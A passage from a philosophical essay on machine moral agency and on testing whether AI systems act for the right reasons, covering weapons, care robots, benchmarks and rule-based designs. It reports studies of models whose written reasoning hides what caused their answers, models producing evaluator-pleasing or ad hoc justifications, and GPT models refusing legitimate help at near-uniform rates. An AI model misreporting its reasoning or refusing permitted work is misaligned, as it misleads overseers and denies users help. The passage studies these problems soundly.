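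She did the right thing, and if her colleague is reliable, she also knew that it was right. What she lacks is what the philosopher Alison Hills calls *moral understanding*, a grasp of why it was right. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes Hills's list of six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. For Nadia, they would be the abilities to:

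- follow someone else's explanation of why she shouldn't answer;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that she shouldn't answer from the fact that Walter asked for privacy;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case from similar facts;
- give the correct reason when someone tells her that she shouldn't answer;
- give the correct reason in a similar case when someone tells her the conclusion.

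Nadia could probably follow an explanation if her colleague gave one. Without one, she will need advice again if Walter's daughter asks to read his letters from the hospital. If Walter changes his mind and wants his son to know everything, Nadia may go on refusing to answer.

One reply is that Nadia can act rightly on reliable advice without understanding the reasons behind it, and that it would be irresponsible to wait until she had worked them out herself. On Sliwa's account, she can also deserve credit for acting rightly, because she wanted to do right and knew what was right. On Arpaly's account, she seems not to deserve that credit, because Walter's request played no part in her decision, though she may deserve credit for something else, such as taking her colleague's warning seriously.

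This reply seems correct about the single act. But advice covers only the cases on which someone has given it, and two of Hills's abilities concern new cases. A machine that has learned only verdicts is in Nadia's position, except that it may fail to detect when it needs advice.

If Arpaly is right about Huck, moral worth also does not require understanding in Hills's sense, because Huck could not have explained why he should help Jim and would have denied that he should. Semler reports a related objection from Sliwa (2017). People sometimes know that something is wrong without being able to say why, and Sliwa thinks Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it.

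### Sparrow's argument that machines cannot be moral

Relying on advice seems more troubling when the adviser is a machine. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, whereas Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of his mortgage, is sensible.

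Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral problems are personal. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him, and if the answer is wrong, he can console himself that he took good advice. Adam cannot hand over his decision, and if he regrets it, his remorse will be about what *he* did. Sparrow accepts that people can seek moral advice, but he thinks its weight depends on who gives it. Advice that might be worth hearing from someone who has faced a similar choice may be empty from someone who has not, and a machine has no life that could give its words weight.

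Sparrow also uses remorse to argue that machines cannot make moral decisions of their own. A moral decision has to be a decision *for* whoever makes it, so the decision-maker must be capable of remorse. We can make sense of remorse only in a being whose life could be damaged by guilt or transformed by forgiveness, and we can tell real remorse from an imitation only in beings with expressive faces and bodies. Sparrow therefore concludes that machines cannot be ethical, however engineers program or train them.

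The step about faces and bodies is the least convincing. A completely paralysed person who communicates by selecting letters on a screen can still express remorse, and we would have no special reason to doubt it. Sparrow could reply that we believe this person because we know they have lived a human life. But then the life matters more than the face, and we would need a separate argument that no machine could have a life of the right kind.

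Sparrow also says that there is no corpus of ethical truths from which a machine could learn, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that moral questions have right and wrong answers. A collection of correct verdicts would be a corpus of ethical truths, even if reading it made nobody wise. He concedes that machines will make choices that have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. His argument is therefore compatible with a machine that always does the right thing. It implies that the people who design and use the machine remain responsible for what it does, and Sparrow thinks that when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use one.

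### Weapons that kill for no reason

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises an argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They argue that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions just as well as people do, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson considers the argument unsound.

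Kant's shopkeeper raises a problem for the view that a weapon must act for the right reasons. If he does nothing wrong by charging fair prices for a bad reason, it is unclear why a weapon that attacks only legitimate targets would do something wrong by attacking them for no reason. Purves and his colleagues answer that most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths, even if they all obeyed the laws of war. But this unease may come from a suspicion that sociopaths would break those laws when nobody was watching. The example asks us to set that suspicion aside, and it is hard to be sure that we have.

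Their view also has an odd implication, which they accept. A landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians faces an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They treat the lack of right reasons as one consideration that a large enough reduction in civilian deaths could outweigh, so they do not conclude that armies should prefer ordinary landmines.

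*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that human soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, since some kill out of hatred or revenge. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Only ideal troops would be better than the weapon in this respect, and even then an army might save lives by sending the weapon.

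In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. They now emphasise that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. This argument no longer assumes that an act needs a good motive to be right, but it does depend on what understanding requires.

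### Judging machines by what they do

Even if a machine's reasons matter, other considerations may matter more. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing autonomous weapons, apart from any financial or military advantages, and that any argument for a ban must outweigh these reasons.

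The roboticist Ronald Arkin would judge autonomous weapons by their conduct. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he asks that a robot behave better than the average human soldier, not that it be morally perfect. He relies mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General, which found that many soldiers had committed or witnessed war crimes, or did not know what counted as one. The study shows that the human standard is lower than one might hope, but it is not evidence that any particular machine would meet that standard.

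A test of conduct alone cannot distinguish between machines that behave equally well but work differently. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan distinguish them using a classification by the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine that always dispenses the correct amount is an *implicit ethical agent*. It behaves as an honest cashier would, but nothing in it represents honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do, so that, in Moor's words, it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

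The cash machine resembles Kant's shopkeeper in lacking a good motive, but it has no bad motive either. Formosa and Ryan's example of an explicit agent is a car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane, and swerves towards the lane with fewer because that will maximise happiness. They admit that its ethics are crude, but the number of people it might hit does determine where it goes. They also expect explicit agents to adapt better to new situations, which even someone who cared only about conduct would have reason to want.

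Moor reserves the term *full ethical agent* for beings that also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. If acting for moral reasons requires consciousness, the car only appears to do so.

### Responding to reasons without consciousness

Semler argues that responding to moral reasons does not require *phenomenal consciousness*, the subjective feel of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where he would injure nobody. He has to notice that someone would be hurt, treat this as counting against the short path, and base his decision on it, so that he would choose differently if the bystander were not there.

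People often notice suffering by feeling something, but Semler points out that they can also learn of a stranger's pain from a written report and weigh that fact without feeling anything. Semler makes a similar case for action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without there being anything it is like to do so. On this account, an unconscious robot would act for a moral reason if it believed a stranger needed help, wanted to do what was right, and helped for that reason.

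The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that moral agents must feel the pull of reasons, and that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain or pleasure. On her view, we must have felt some kinds of pain, but not every kind. Semler replies that having felt some pain does not seem to explain what we understand. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach someone what depression is like, and nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

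These examples show that a person can understand the moral importance of an experience they have never had, but everyone in them is conscious, so they don't show that a being with no experiences at all could do the same. Semler acknowledges this and calls the claim partly speculative, because no such being exists to examine. Semler concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who think consciousness is necessary. That seems fair for the ability to take account of pain in decisions, but less clearly so for *caring* about pain, which Véliz thinks moral agency requires. Semler says that an unconscious agent could desire that others be well off, and much of the disagreement between the two is about whether that counts as caring.

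Purves and his colleagues also argued that machines cannot make moral judgments because no set of rules can capture morality. Semler answers that this would be a problem with how engineers program machines, not with the machines' lack of consciousness. The argument also has less force against systems that learn from examples. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects their view that robots cannot appreciate reasons, arguing that it rests on an outdated picture of AI. It adds that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they would be more useful if they could interpret and respond to blame.

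In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that people should keep making certain decisions themselves even if unconscious machines become moral agents, because such machines would differ from people in their moral status and in what they can feel.

### Whether anyone acts from the ultimate ground

Arpaly says that people deserve credit for acting on the reasons that make an act right. Who deserves credit then depends on whether those reasons include the immediate facts of the situation or only the ultimate ground that a moral theory gives. Suppose a woman pulls a child out of a pond because he is drowning. A utilitarian may say that the rescue was right because it produced the most welfare, and a contractualist may say that it was right because no one could reasonably reject a principle requiring it. The woman was thinking about neither. If only the ultimate ground counts, she deserves no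 credit on either theory, which is absurd.

Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, argues that accounts like Arpaly's and Markovits's don't always give a clear answer about who deserves credit. A moral theory identifies right-making features at several levels, and a person can have the right attitude to a feature at one level and the wrong attitude to a feature at another. These accounts therefore need to specify which level matters.

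Requiring a care robot to act from the ultimate ground of morality would hold it to a higher standard than people apply to the woman at the pond, whom they praise without waiting for philosophers to settle what that ground is. If several theories give the same verdicts and are equally believable, nobody can establish which ground is the ultimate one, so the robot's designers wouldn't know what to build and no inspector could confirm that they had succeeded.

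On Arpaly's account, a person can act for the right reasons without knowing that they are the right ones. If utilitarianism is true, someone moved by total welfare acts from the ultimate ground, even if nobody can prove the theory. Underdetermination therefore means that nobody can tell who acts from the ultimate ground, though some people may still do so. This is still a serious problem for the demand that people act from that ground, because people are often confident that someone deserves credit, and they could not be confident if credit depended on a fact that nobody can discover.

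Sliwa's account avoids the difficulty because it requires people to know that an act is right but doesn't require them to know what ultimately makes it right. It would therefore suit constructive deonticists, who accept verdicts while withholding belief in moral theories.

Someone could also reply that machines should meet a higher standard than people, because designers choose a machine's reasons in advance and may install them in thousands of copies, whereas no one designs the woman at the pond. This is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly and expect better conduct from them, but a poor reason to impose a requirement that nobody could check.

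A more promising standard is based on intermediate reasons. The woman acted because the child was drowning, and Huck acted because Jim was a person who would lose his freedom. Utilitarians and contractualists can accept both as reasons, and people are usually surer of these reasons than of any theory. Semler says moral agents need some sense of what falls within morality but not a correct moral theory.

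Portmore argues that even act-utilitarians should ultimately care about people or their welfare, rather than about whether acts maximise utility. Rule-utilitarians can care about people too, and followers of Ross can care about such things as fidelity and justice. So agents who accept different criteria of rightness may still be concerned for the same child in the pond. But Portmore also requires people to value what matters *in the right way*, and moral theories disagree about what that way is, since some hold that we should promote people's welfare and others that we should respect them.

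Traditional act-consequentialists have more trouble giving people credit for acting on intermediate reasons, because they deny that Dana's promise made it right to visit Leo. On an account like Arpaly's, it seems to follow that Dana deserves no credit for keeping her promise. Markovits finds that her own account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she takes this as an objection to utilitarianism. A utilitarian could answer that we should praise Dana because people who care about their promises generally do more good. But this gives her credit for having a useful motive, not for responding to what made the visit right.

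If Markovits's argument succeeds, judgments about credit, like judgments about blame and regret, could favour one theory over another that gives the same verdicts. Asking designers to take the ultimate ground into account would then be somewhat less unreasonable. But the judgments that favoured one theory would be about intermediate reasons, such as the judgment that Dana deserves credit for caring about her promise.

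People also disagree about some intermediate reasons, and they may give different weight to the ones they agree on. Ron, an extremist, thinks ethnicity determines whom he may kill, and many people who are not extremists disagree about how much animal suffering counts. The claim that intermediate reasons are less disputed is plausible for promises and pain, but it does not give designers a complete list of reasons.

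Suppose the care robot leaves Walter's card game because it promised to help Ruth, and would have gone to her wherever its charger was. It then acts from an intermediate reason, at least in Semler's sense. Arpaly, who takes concern to be a kind of desire, would also ask how much concern the act shows. She lists three imperfect signs of concern: what people feel, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them. The robot might notice that Ruth is upset before anyone else does, and keep trying to reach her when someone blocks the corridor. Whether it could also feel anything is a separate question that underdetermination doesn't help to answer. A robot that acted from the true ultimate ground of morality but felt nothing would still face Véliz's and Sparrow's objections.

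## Giving reasons to others, and testing whether they are the real ones

Ruth and Walter have each had a fall, and the care home can pay for only one course of physiotherapy. A program that ranks the residents gives it to Ruth, which we can assume is the right decision. When Walter asks why he didn't get it, the manager tells him that the program has an excellent record.

Many people would think he deserves a better answer. Nobody at the home can be certain that the decision is right. The program might have a record that Walter could hardly walk before his fall, when in fact he walked to the shops every day, and he is the person most likely to notice the mistake. The home can't explain only the wrong decisions, because people often find out which ones are wrong by examining the reasons. Walter could also use the reasons to plan. If Ruth got the place because she had agreed to exercise every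 day, he could agree to do the same before the next course.

A contractualist might add that Walter is owed reasons even if he could do nothing with them. The decision puts someone else's claim ahead of his, and people may do that only on grounds they could justify to him. A consequentialist would defend giving reasons by its results, such as fewer errors and more trust. They might disagree about whether a flawless program that explained nothing would wrong Walter, but both could want a real care home to explain its decisions.

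Walter can contest intermediate reasons. If the manager says that Ruth is more likely to walk again, Walter can ask to see the medical evidence. He would find it much harder to contest the claim that the decision maximises total welfare.

### Whether a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and patients were right to take it because it worked. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar standard for aircraft, in which an autopilot is safe if it avoids accidents in a very high number of cases. If the care home insisted on explanations, it might have to use a program that was easier to explain but less accurate, and some residents who could have walked again would not.

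This is a strong argument where people can measure success, as they can by checking whether a headache has gone away. But nothing that happens later will show whether Ruth should have had the place. Even if she recovers fully, Walter may have had the stronger claim because the home cancelled his last course. To measure the program's record, someone has to judge a set of cases independently, and Walter could reasonably ask who judged them and for what reasons.

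The comparison with medicine also leaves out a reason that patients do receive. They can take aspirin without knowing how it works, but they expect the doctor to say why they need it. Likewise, Walter doesn't need to know how the program does its calculations, but he wants to know what counted against him.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, treat the need for explanation as a matter of degree. The easiest systems to build explain nothing or have a second model that explains their decisions afterwards, while the hardest have workings that people can follow step by step. Vijayaraghavan and Badea accept that low-stakes decisions may need no explanation, but they treat every decision that requires moral consideration as potentially high-stakes. That seems too broad, since a robot that decides whom to serve tea first should be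 fair but hardly needs to explain its choice.

### Reasons that fit a decision without causing it

Suppose the program does give a reason: Ruth is more likely to walk again. This is true and supports the decision. But the program may have ranked the residents by age, and Ruth is younger than Walter. If younger residents have usually been more likely to recover, both explanations fit its past decisions. If the program did rank by age, its *stated reason* is Ruth's chance of recovery, while its *operative reason* is her age.

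Underdetermination makes this kind of mismatch easy to produce, because software that writes explanations only has to find one that fits the verdict. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay about his laboratory's research, Lazar writes that current language models can easily generate ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem.

Such a justification may still be sound, and Walter can check whether it is. But it could mislead him about how the program will treat him next time. If he proved that his chance of recovery was as good as Ruth's, a program that ranked people by age would still put her first.

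Deontically equivalent moral theories give the same verdict in every case, so no case can decide between them. But what caused a program's decision is an ordinary fact about the program, and its internal workings may show which of two explanations is correct even if both predict the same decisions.

### Agreement with expert verdicts

The simplest test of a system's moral judgment is to compare its verdicts with those of experts. MedEthEx, an early program described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, learned from a professional medical ethicist. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how each response bore on four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and chose the right response. The program then found a procedure that reproduced all those choices. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best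 it predicted what one ethicist would say.

Agreement in verdicts also reveals little about reasons. Vijayaraghavan and Badea discuss the "Moral Turing Test", proposed by Colin Allen and colleagues, in which two systems have the same moral status if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A machine could pass by memorising enough answers. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

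Some measures of agreement are also misleading. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. Both can be true because correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is perfect, although the ratings match for only one act.

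Agreement on familiar cases may not extend to new ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The similarity between human and model ratings fell significantly, though by different amounts for different models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments.

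### Ratings of written justifications

Another approach is to ask people how good a system's explanations are. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates and GPT-4 to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer.

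They showed the pairs to 286 American adults without saying that a computer had written half of the answers. The participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven of ten qualities, including trustworthiness, fairness and rationality. Ratings on the other three, which included compassion, did not differ significantly. The researchers then told the participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and four-fifths of them identified the computer's answer more than half the time.

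GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. To reduce such differences, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) shortened some of a model's answers or added typos. It also asked raters separately whether they agreed with the judgment and with the justification.

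According to The Decoder, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times ethics column. But ratings also depend on who people think wrote the text. *A moral Turing test*, a later series of experiments, found that people were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was.

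These ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, which matters because Walter can't use an explanation he can't follow. But a rater who sees only the text can't tell whether the stated reason had any effect on the decision. Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that training on human preferences has led models to produce answers that appeal to evaluators at the expense of truth.

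### Scoring moral reasoning against criteria

Recent benchmarks are designed to rely less on general impressions. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) scores a model's numerical moral ratings separately from its justifications, which it compares with sample human ones. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria covering 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular consideration or explain how two considerations affect each other. Another language model then decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

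*MoReBench* does not reward a particular verdict. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. When the benchmark scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering, the models met 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically.

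Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that low scores partly reflect the design of the test. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for each dilemma. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored about 70 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also concluded that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards. After they used language models to rewrite those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

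This suggests that the original scores underestimated the models. However, a Llama model with only three billion parameters covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, nearly as much as the leading models. Zhu and Lazar take such results as evidence that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. The small model's score could also mean that the measure is lenient, because a long list of considerations will probably include most of those a philosopher would mention. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

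Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can tell which features of a case are morally relevant without being told. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers to 12 published cases, and none of the six models did worse than ordinary people on any of five skills, such as identifying these features and weighing them. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. This time, 586 people judged three of the models worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features.

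Newer models seem to have largely overcome this weakness. Lazar reports a 1,000-case test in which irrelevant details, distracting remarks and surrounding conversation barely changed which features the models identified. But even when a model lists the right features, something else can still affect its verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

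### Changing one feature at a time

A tester can change one feature of a case to see whether it affects the verdict. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed tests of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral *performance*, producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them because of morally relevant considerations (University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter, 2026). They recommend unfamiliar cases with many features that testers can vary, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable when it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

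Suppose Tomas tells his wife, Irena, that he has to work late. The tester starts with the first two cases in this table, which differ only in the purpose of the lie, and then adds the others.

| What the lie hides | Day | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas is at the pub | Monday | Wrong |
| Tomas is arranging a surprise party for Irena | Monday | Permissible |
| Tomas is at the pub | Tuesday | Wrong |
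| Tomas is at a party without Irena | Monday | Wrong |

A model that condemns every lie will give the wrong verdict about the surprise party. If a model's verdict about the pub changes between Monday and Tuesday, something irrelevant is affecting it. A model that approves of any lie involving a party gets the first three cases right and fails only the last. Some other shortcut might fit all four, so passing them is evidence that the model responds to the purpose of the lie, but not proof.

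The same method can test a stated reason. If the model's output calls the lie about the pub wrong because Irena would object to it, the tester can add that she wouldn't mind. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason may have had no effect. But there might be two reasons, each sufficient by itself, such as Irena's objection and a promise from Tomas never to lie to her. The tester should also remove the promise, then restore each reason separately. If the verdict is "wrong" with either reason alone and "acceptable" with neither, both reasons affect it.

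Models' answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to a case's content. The *Nature* paper describes models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief written reply. Testers therefore need to repeat each case in different words and formats before they attribute a different verdict to the feature they changed.

Lazar and two colleagues, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, used this approach to study rules. They asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and included control cases in which a refusal would be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok often helped in both kinds of case, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. If a GPT model refused and explained that the rule served a good purpose, we would have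 little reason to think that the purpose had affected its decision, since it would probably have refused anyway.

In another of the laboratory's experiments, researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version giving more reason to choose it than the one before. One set might describe saving one life, then two, then five, and so on. The researchers asked models to choose between these versions and other statements, and checked whether each stronger version won at least as often as the weaker ones. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model with only its initial training on text scored 10 per cent.

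All these tests depend on prior judgments about which features matter. People from different moral traditions can agree about surprise parties and days of the week but may expect different verdicts when a child disobeys a parent. The *Nature* proposal calls this the problem of pluralism and says that it may require separate evaluations for different cultures. Pairs of cases also can't show which of two deontically equivalent theories a system follows.

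### What written reasoning reveals

The reasoning that a language model writes before it answers is often an incomplete record of what caused the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer but usually did not mention the hint in their reasoning.

Outsiders may not see the original reasoning. *MoReBench* notes that for closed models, including OpenAI's, the visible text is usually a generated summary. It also found that the quality of a model's reasoning was only loosely related to the quality of its final answer. Across models, the correlation was 0.47 after adjusting for length and 0.21 without the adjustment, and neither figure was statistically significant. Some smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same company, possibly because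 larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Written reasoning tells us more about how a model reached its answer when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the model must then rely partly on the text. A verdict about Tomas and the pub does not require a long chain of steps, so a model could reach it first and write a justification afterwards. Researchers can test for this by changing a step in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model reaches the same verdict whatever the text says, the text probably did not produce the verdict.

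### Inspecting a system's internal workings

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it processes a case. They often do this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects some property from those numbers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes to study whether models represent different kinds of moral consideration in different ways. An earlier paper in the same series found that a probe could detect moral content even in the first layer of OLMo-2, an open model. Detection this early may largely reflect vocabulary, since words like "steal" and "betray" are easy to recognise.

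A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The care robot had an accurate record of its promise, even though it went to Ruth's room for its charger. To find out whether the information affects a verdict, researchers have to change it inside the model. For example, they could suppress the pattern that seems to represent Irena's objection and see whether the model still condemns the lie. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes on a model's internal states in this way, and notes that the closest earlier evaluations judged the reasoning process only from outside.

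An intervention can reveal a cause even when two explanations predict the same verdict in every case. But the result is only as reliable as the researchers' interpretation of the pattern they changed. The pattern might represent disapproval in general rather than Irena's objection. Suppressing it could also disrupt other parts of the model, or leave the verdict unchanged because a second pattern carries the same information.

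These methods require access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell closed models usually do not give to outsiders. An inspector acting for Walter could still run the physiotherapy program on altered records. If the inspector swapped Walter's age with Ruth's, changed nothing else, and found that Walter now came first, then Ruth's chance of recovery was not the whole reason he lost the place.

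## Designing systems when the right moral theory is unsettled

Suppose the care home hires engineers to build a new robot for Ruth, Walter and the other residents. The engineers do not know whether utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, contractualism or some other theory is true, and the home wants the robot by spring. They could leave theories out and enforce a few verdicts that nobody disputes. They could give the robot intermediate reasons and a way to weigh them. Or they could install several theories and a procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

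### Enforcing agreed verdicts

The simplest design is a filter. The robot's ordinary software proposes actions, and a separate component blocks any that break a fixed list of rules, such as a ban on giving a second dose within six hours. *Acting for the Right Reasons: Creating Reason-Sensitive Artificial Moral Agents* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a "normative supervisor" that other researchers built along these lines for reinforcement learning agents.

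A filter works well for a medicine cupboard, where doctors agree about the verdicts and engineers can list nearly every situation in advance. It works less well when the robot is in a corridor at night. Suppose one rule forbids the robot to enter a bedroom without permission, and another requires it to go to anyone who cries for help. If Ruth cries out but doesn't answer the robot's knock, every option breaks a rule, so the filter blocks them all. The people who wrote the rules may know which one matters more here, and why, but they didn't give the robot the ranking or the reasons.

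### Rules that can defeat one another

The philosopher John Horty, who took part in the Dagstuhl seminar, developed a logic for such conflicts. Each of its *default rules* links a fact to a kind of action that the fact favours. A stronger rule can override a default rule in one case without preventing it from applying in the next.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues apply this logic to a simulated robot that carries parcels across a narrow bridge. If someone is on the bridge, that is a reason to wait, because the robot would push them into the water. If someone is drowning, that is a reason to rescue them. The second rule ranks above the first. To work out what it ought to do, the robot looks for a set of rules that contains exactly those that pass three tests:

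- *Triggered.* The fact in the rule holds.
- *Not conflicted.* The robot can do what the rule favours together with what the set requires.
- *Not defeated.* No triggered rule of higher rank favours an incompatible action.

Horty calls such a set a *proper scenario*. Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, so that the robot cannot both wait and attempt the rescue. The rescue rule defeats the waiting rule, so the only proper scenario contains the rescue rule alone. If nobody had ranked the rules, there would be two proper scenarios, one for each rule, and the robot would pick between them at random.

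Suppose the robot chooses to wait. A human judge then tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the robot has no rule to rescue people who are drowning, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above every rule it has just acted on. The judge's reason is useful because the verdict alone would also fit a rule to rescue anyone in the water, including people who are swimming safely.

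But the update can go too far. If the robot was also following a rule about keeping its parcel dry, the update ranks rescue above that rule too, although the judge never mentioned parcels. That ranking is sensible, but the method would produce it even if it weren't. Baum and colleagues also leave open what the robot should do when judges contradict each other.

Many logical formalisms can accommodate competing moral theories, which Fisher and colleagues count as an advantage. Horty's ranking accommodates some theories more easily than others. It compares rules one at a time, so ten weak reasons cannot together defeat a stronger one unless someone writes a further rule for the combination. A utilitarian thinks that small harms do add up, and so would need a great many further rules.

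*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logic to govern a language model. A moral module applies default rules to decide which kinds of action are permissible, the language model chooses among them, and a guard checks the chosen action before it happens. The paper's example is a therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser then says the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranked above the privacy rule.

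Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked foreseeable harm against a patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either course and the language model chooses. The part of the system whose reasons are hardest to inspect therefore decides the hardest question in the example. A random choice would at least have no hidden reason, but calling the adviser would be better than either.

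Where the rules do settle a case, this design supplies more of the "why" than a filter does, because the system represents intermediate reasons, uses them to determine what it may do, and can state them. Jahn and colleagues point out that none of this requires a single true moral theory. People with different theories are more likely to disagree about the rankings than about the reasons, and whoever gives the feedback decides the rankings.

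### Duties with numbers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, based their medical program MedEthEx on Ross's view that there are several basic duties, which can conflict. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* describes one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. Each option gets a number for how far it fulfils or violates each duty.

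| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Ethicists say the system should not notify anyone. The Andersons' program learned from four of the eighteen possible cases of one type of dilemma, and the principle it found matched the ethicists' verdicts in the other fourteen. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. A robot that followed the principle would accept Ruth's refusal of her heart tablet, because she understands what the tablet is for, but might try again with a confused patient.

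Hooker and Kim object that the design depends on ethicists' intuitions, which may be no more reliable than other people's. The evidence they cite for this is indirect, because it mostly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. A more serious problem is that the program has nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not decide such cases, but Hooker and Kim point out that declining to choose is also a choice.

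They also find the numbers arbitrary. Suppose a company could please its stockholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If there are ten thousand stockholders and each gains 1, the violation of her autonomy has to count as −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one. This objection depends on the system adding the numbers up. The principle the program found uses thresholds instead, and it never overrides a fully autonomous decision, however great the benefit. But that principle covers only one patient's refusal of treatment, so it doesn't apply to the manager's case.

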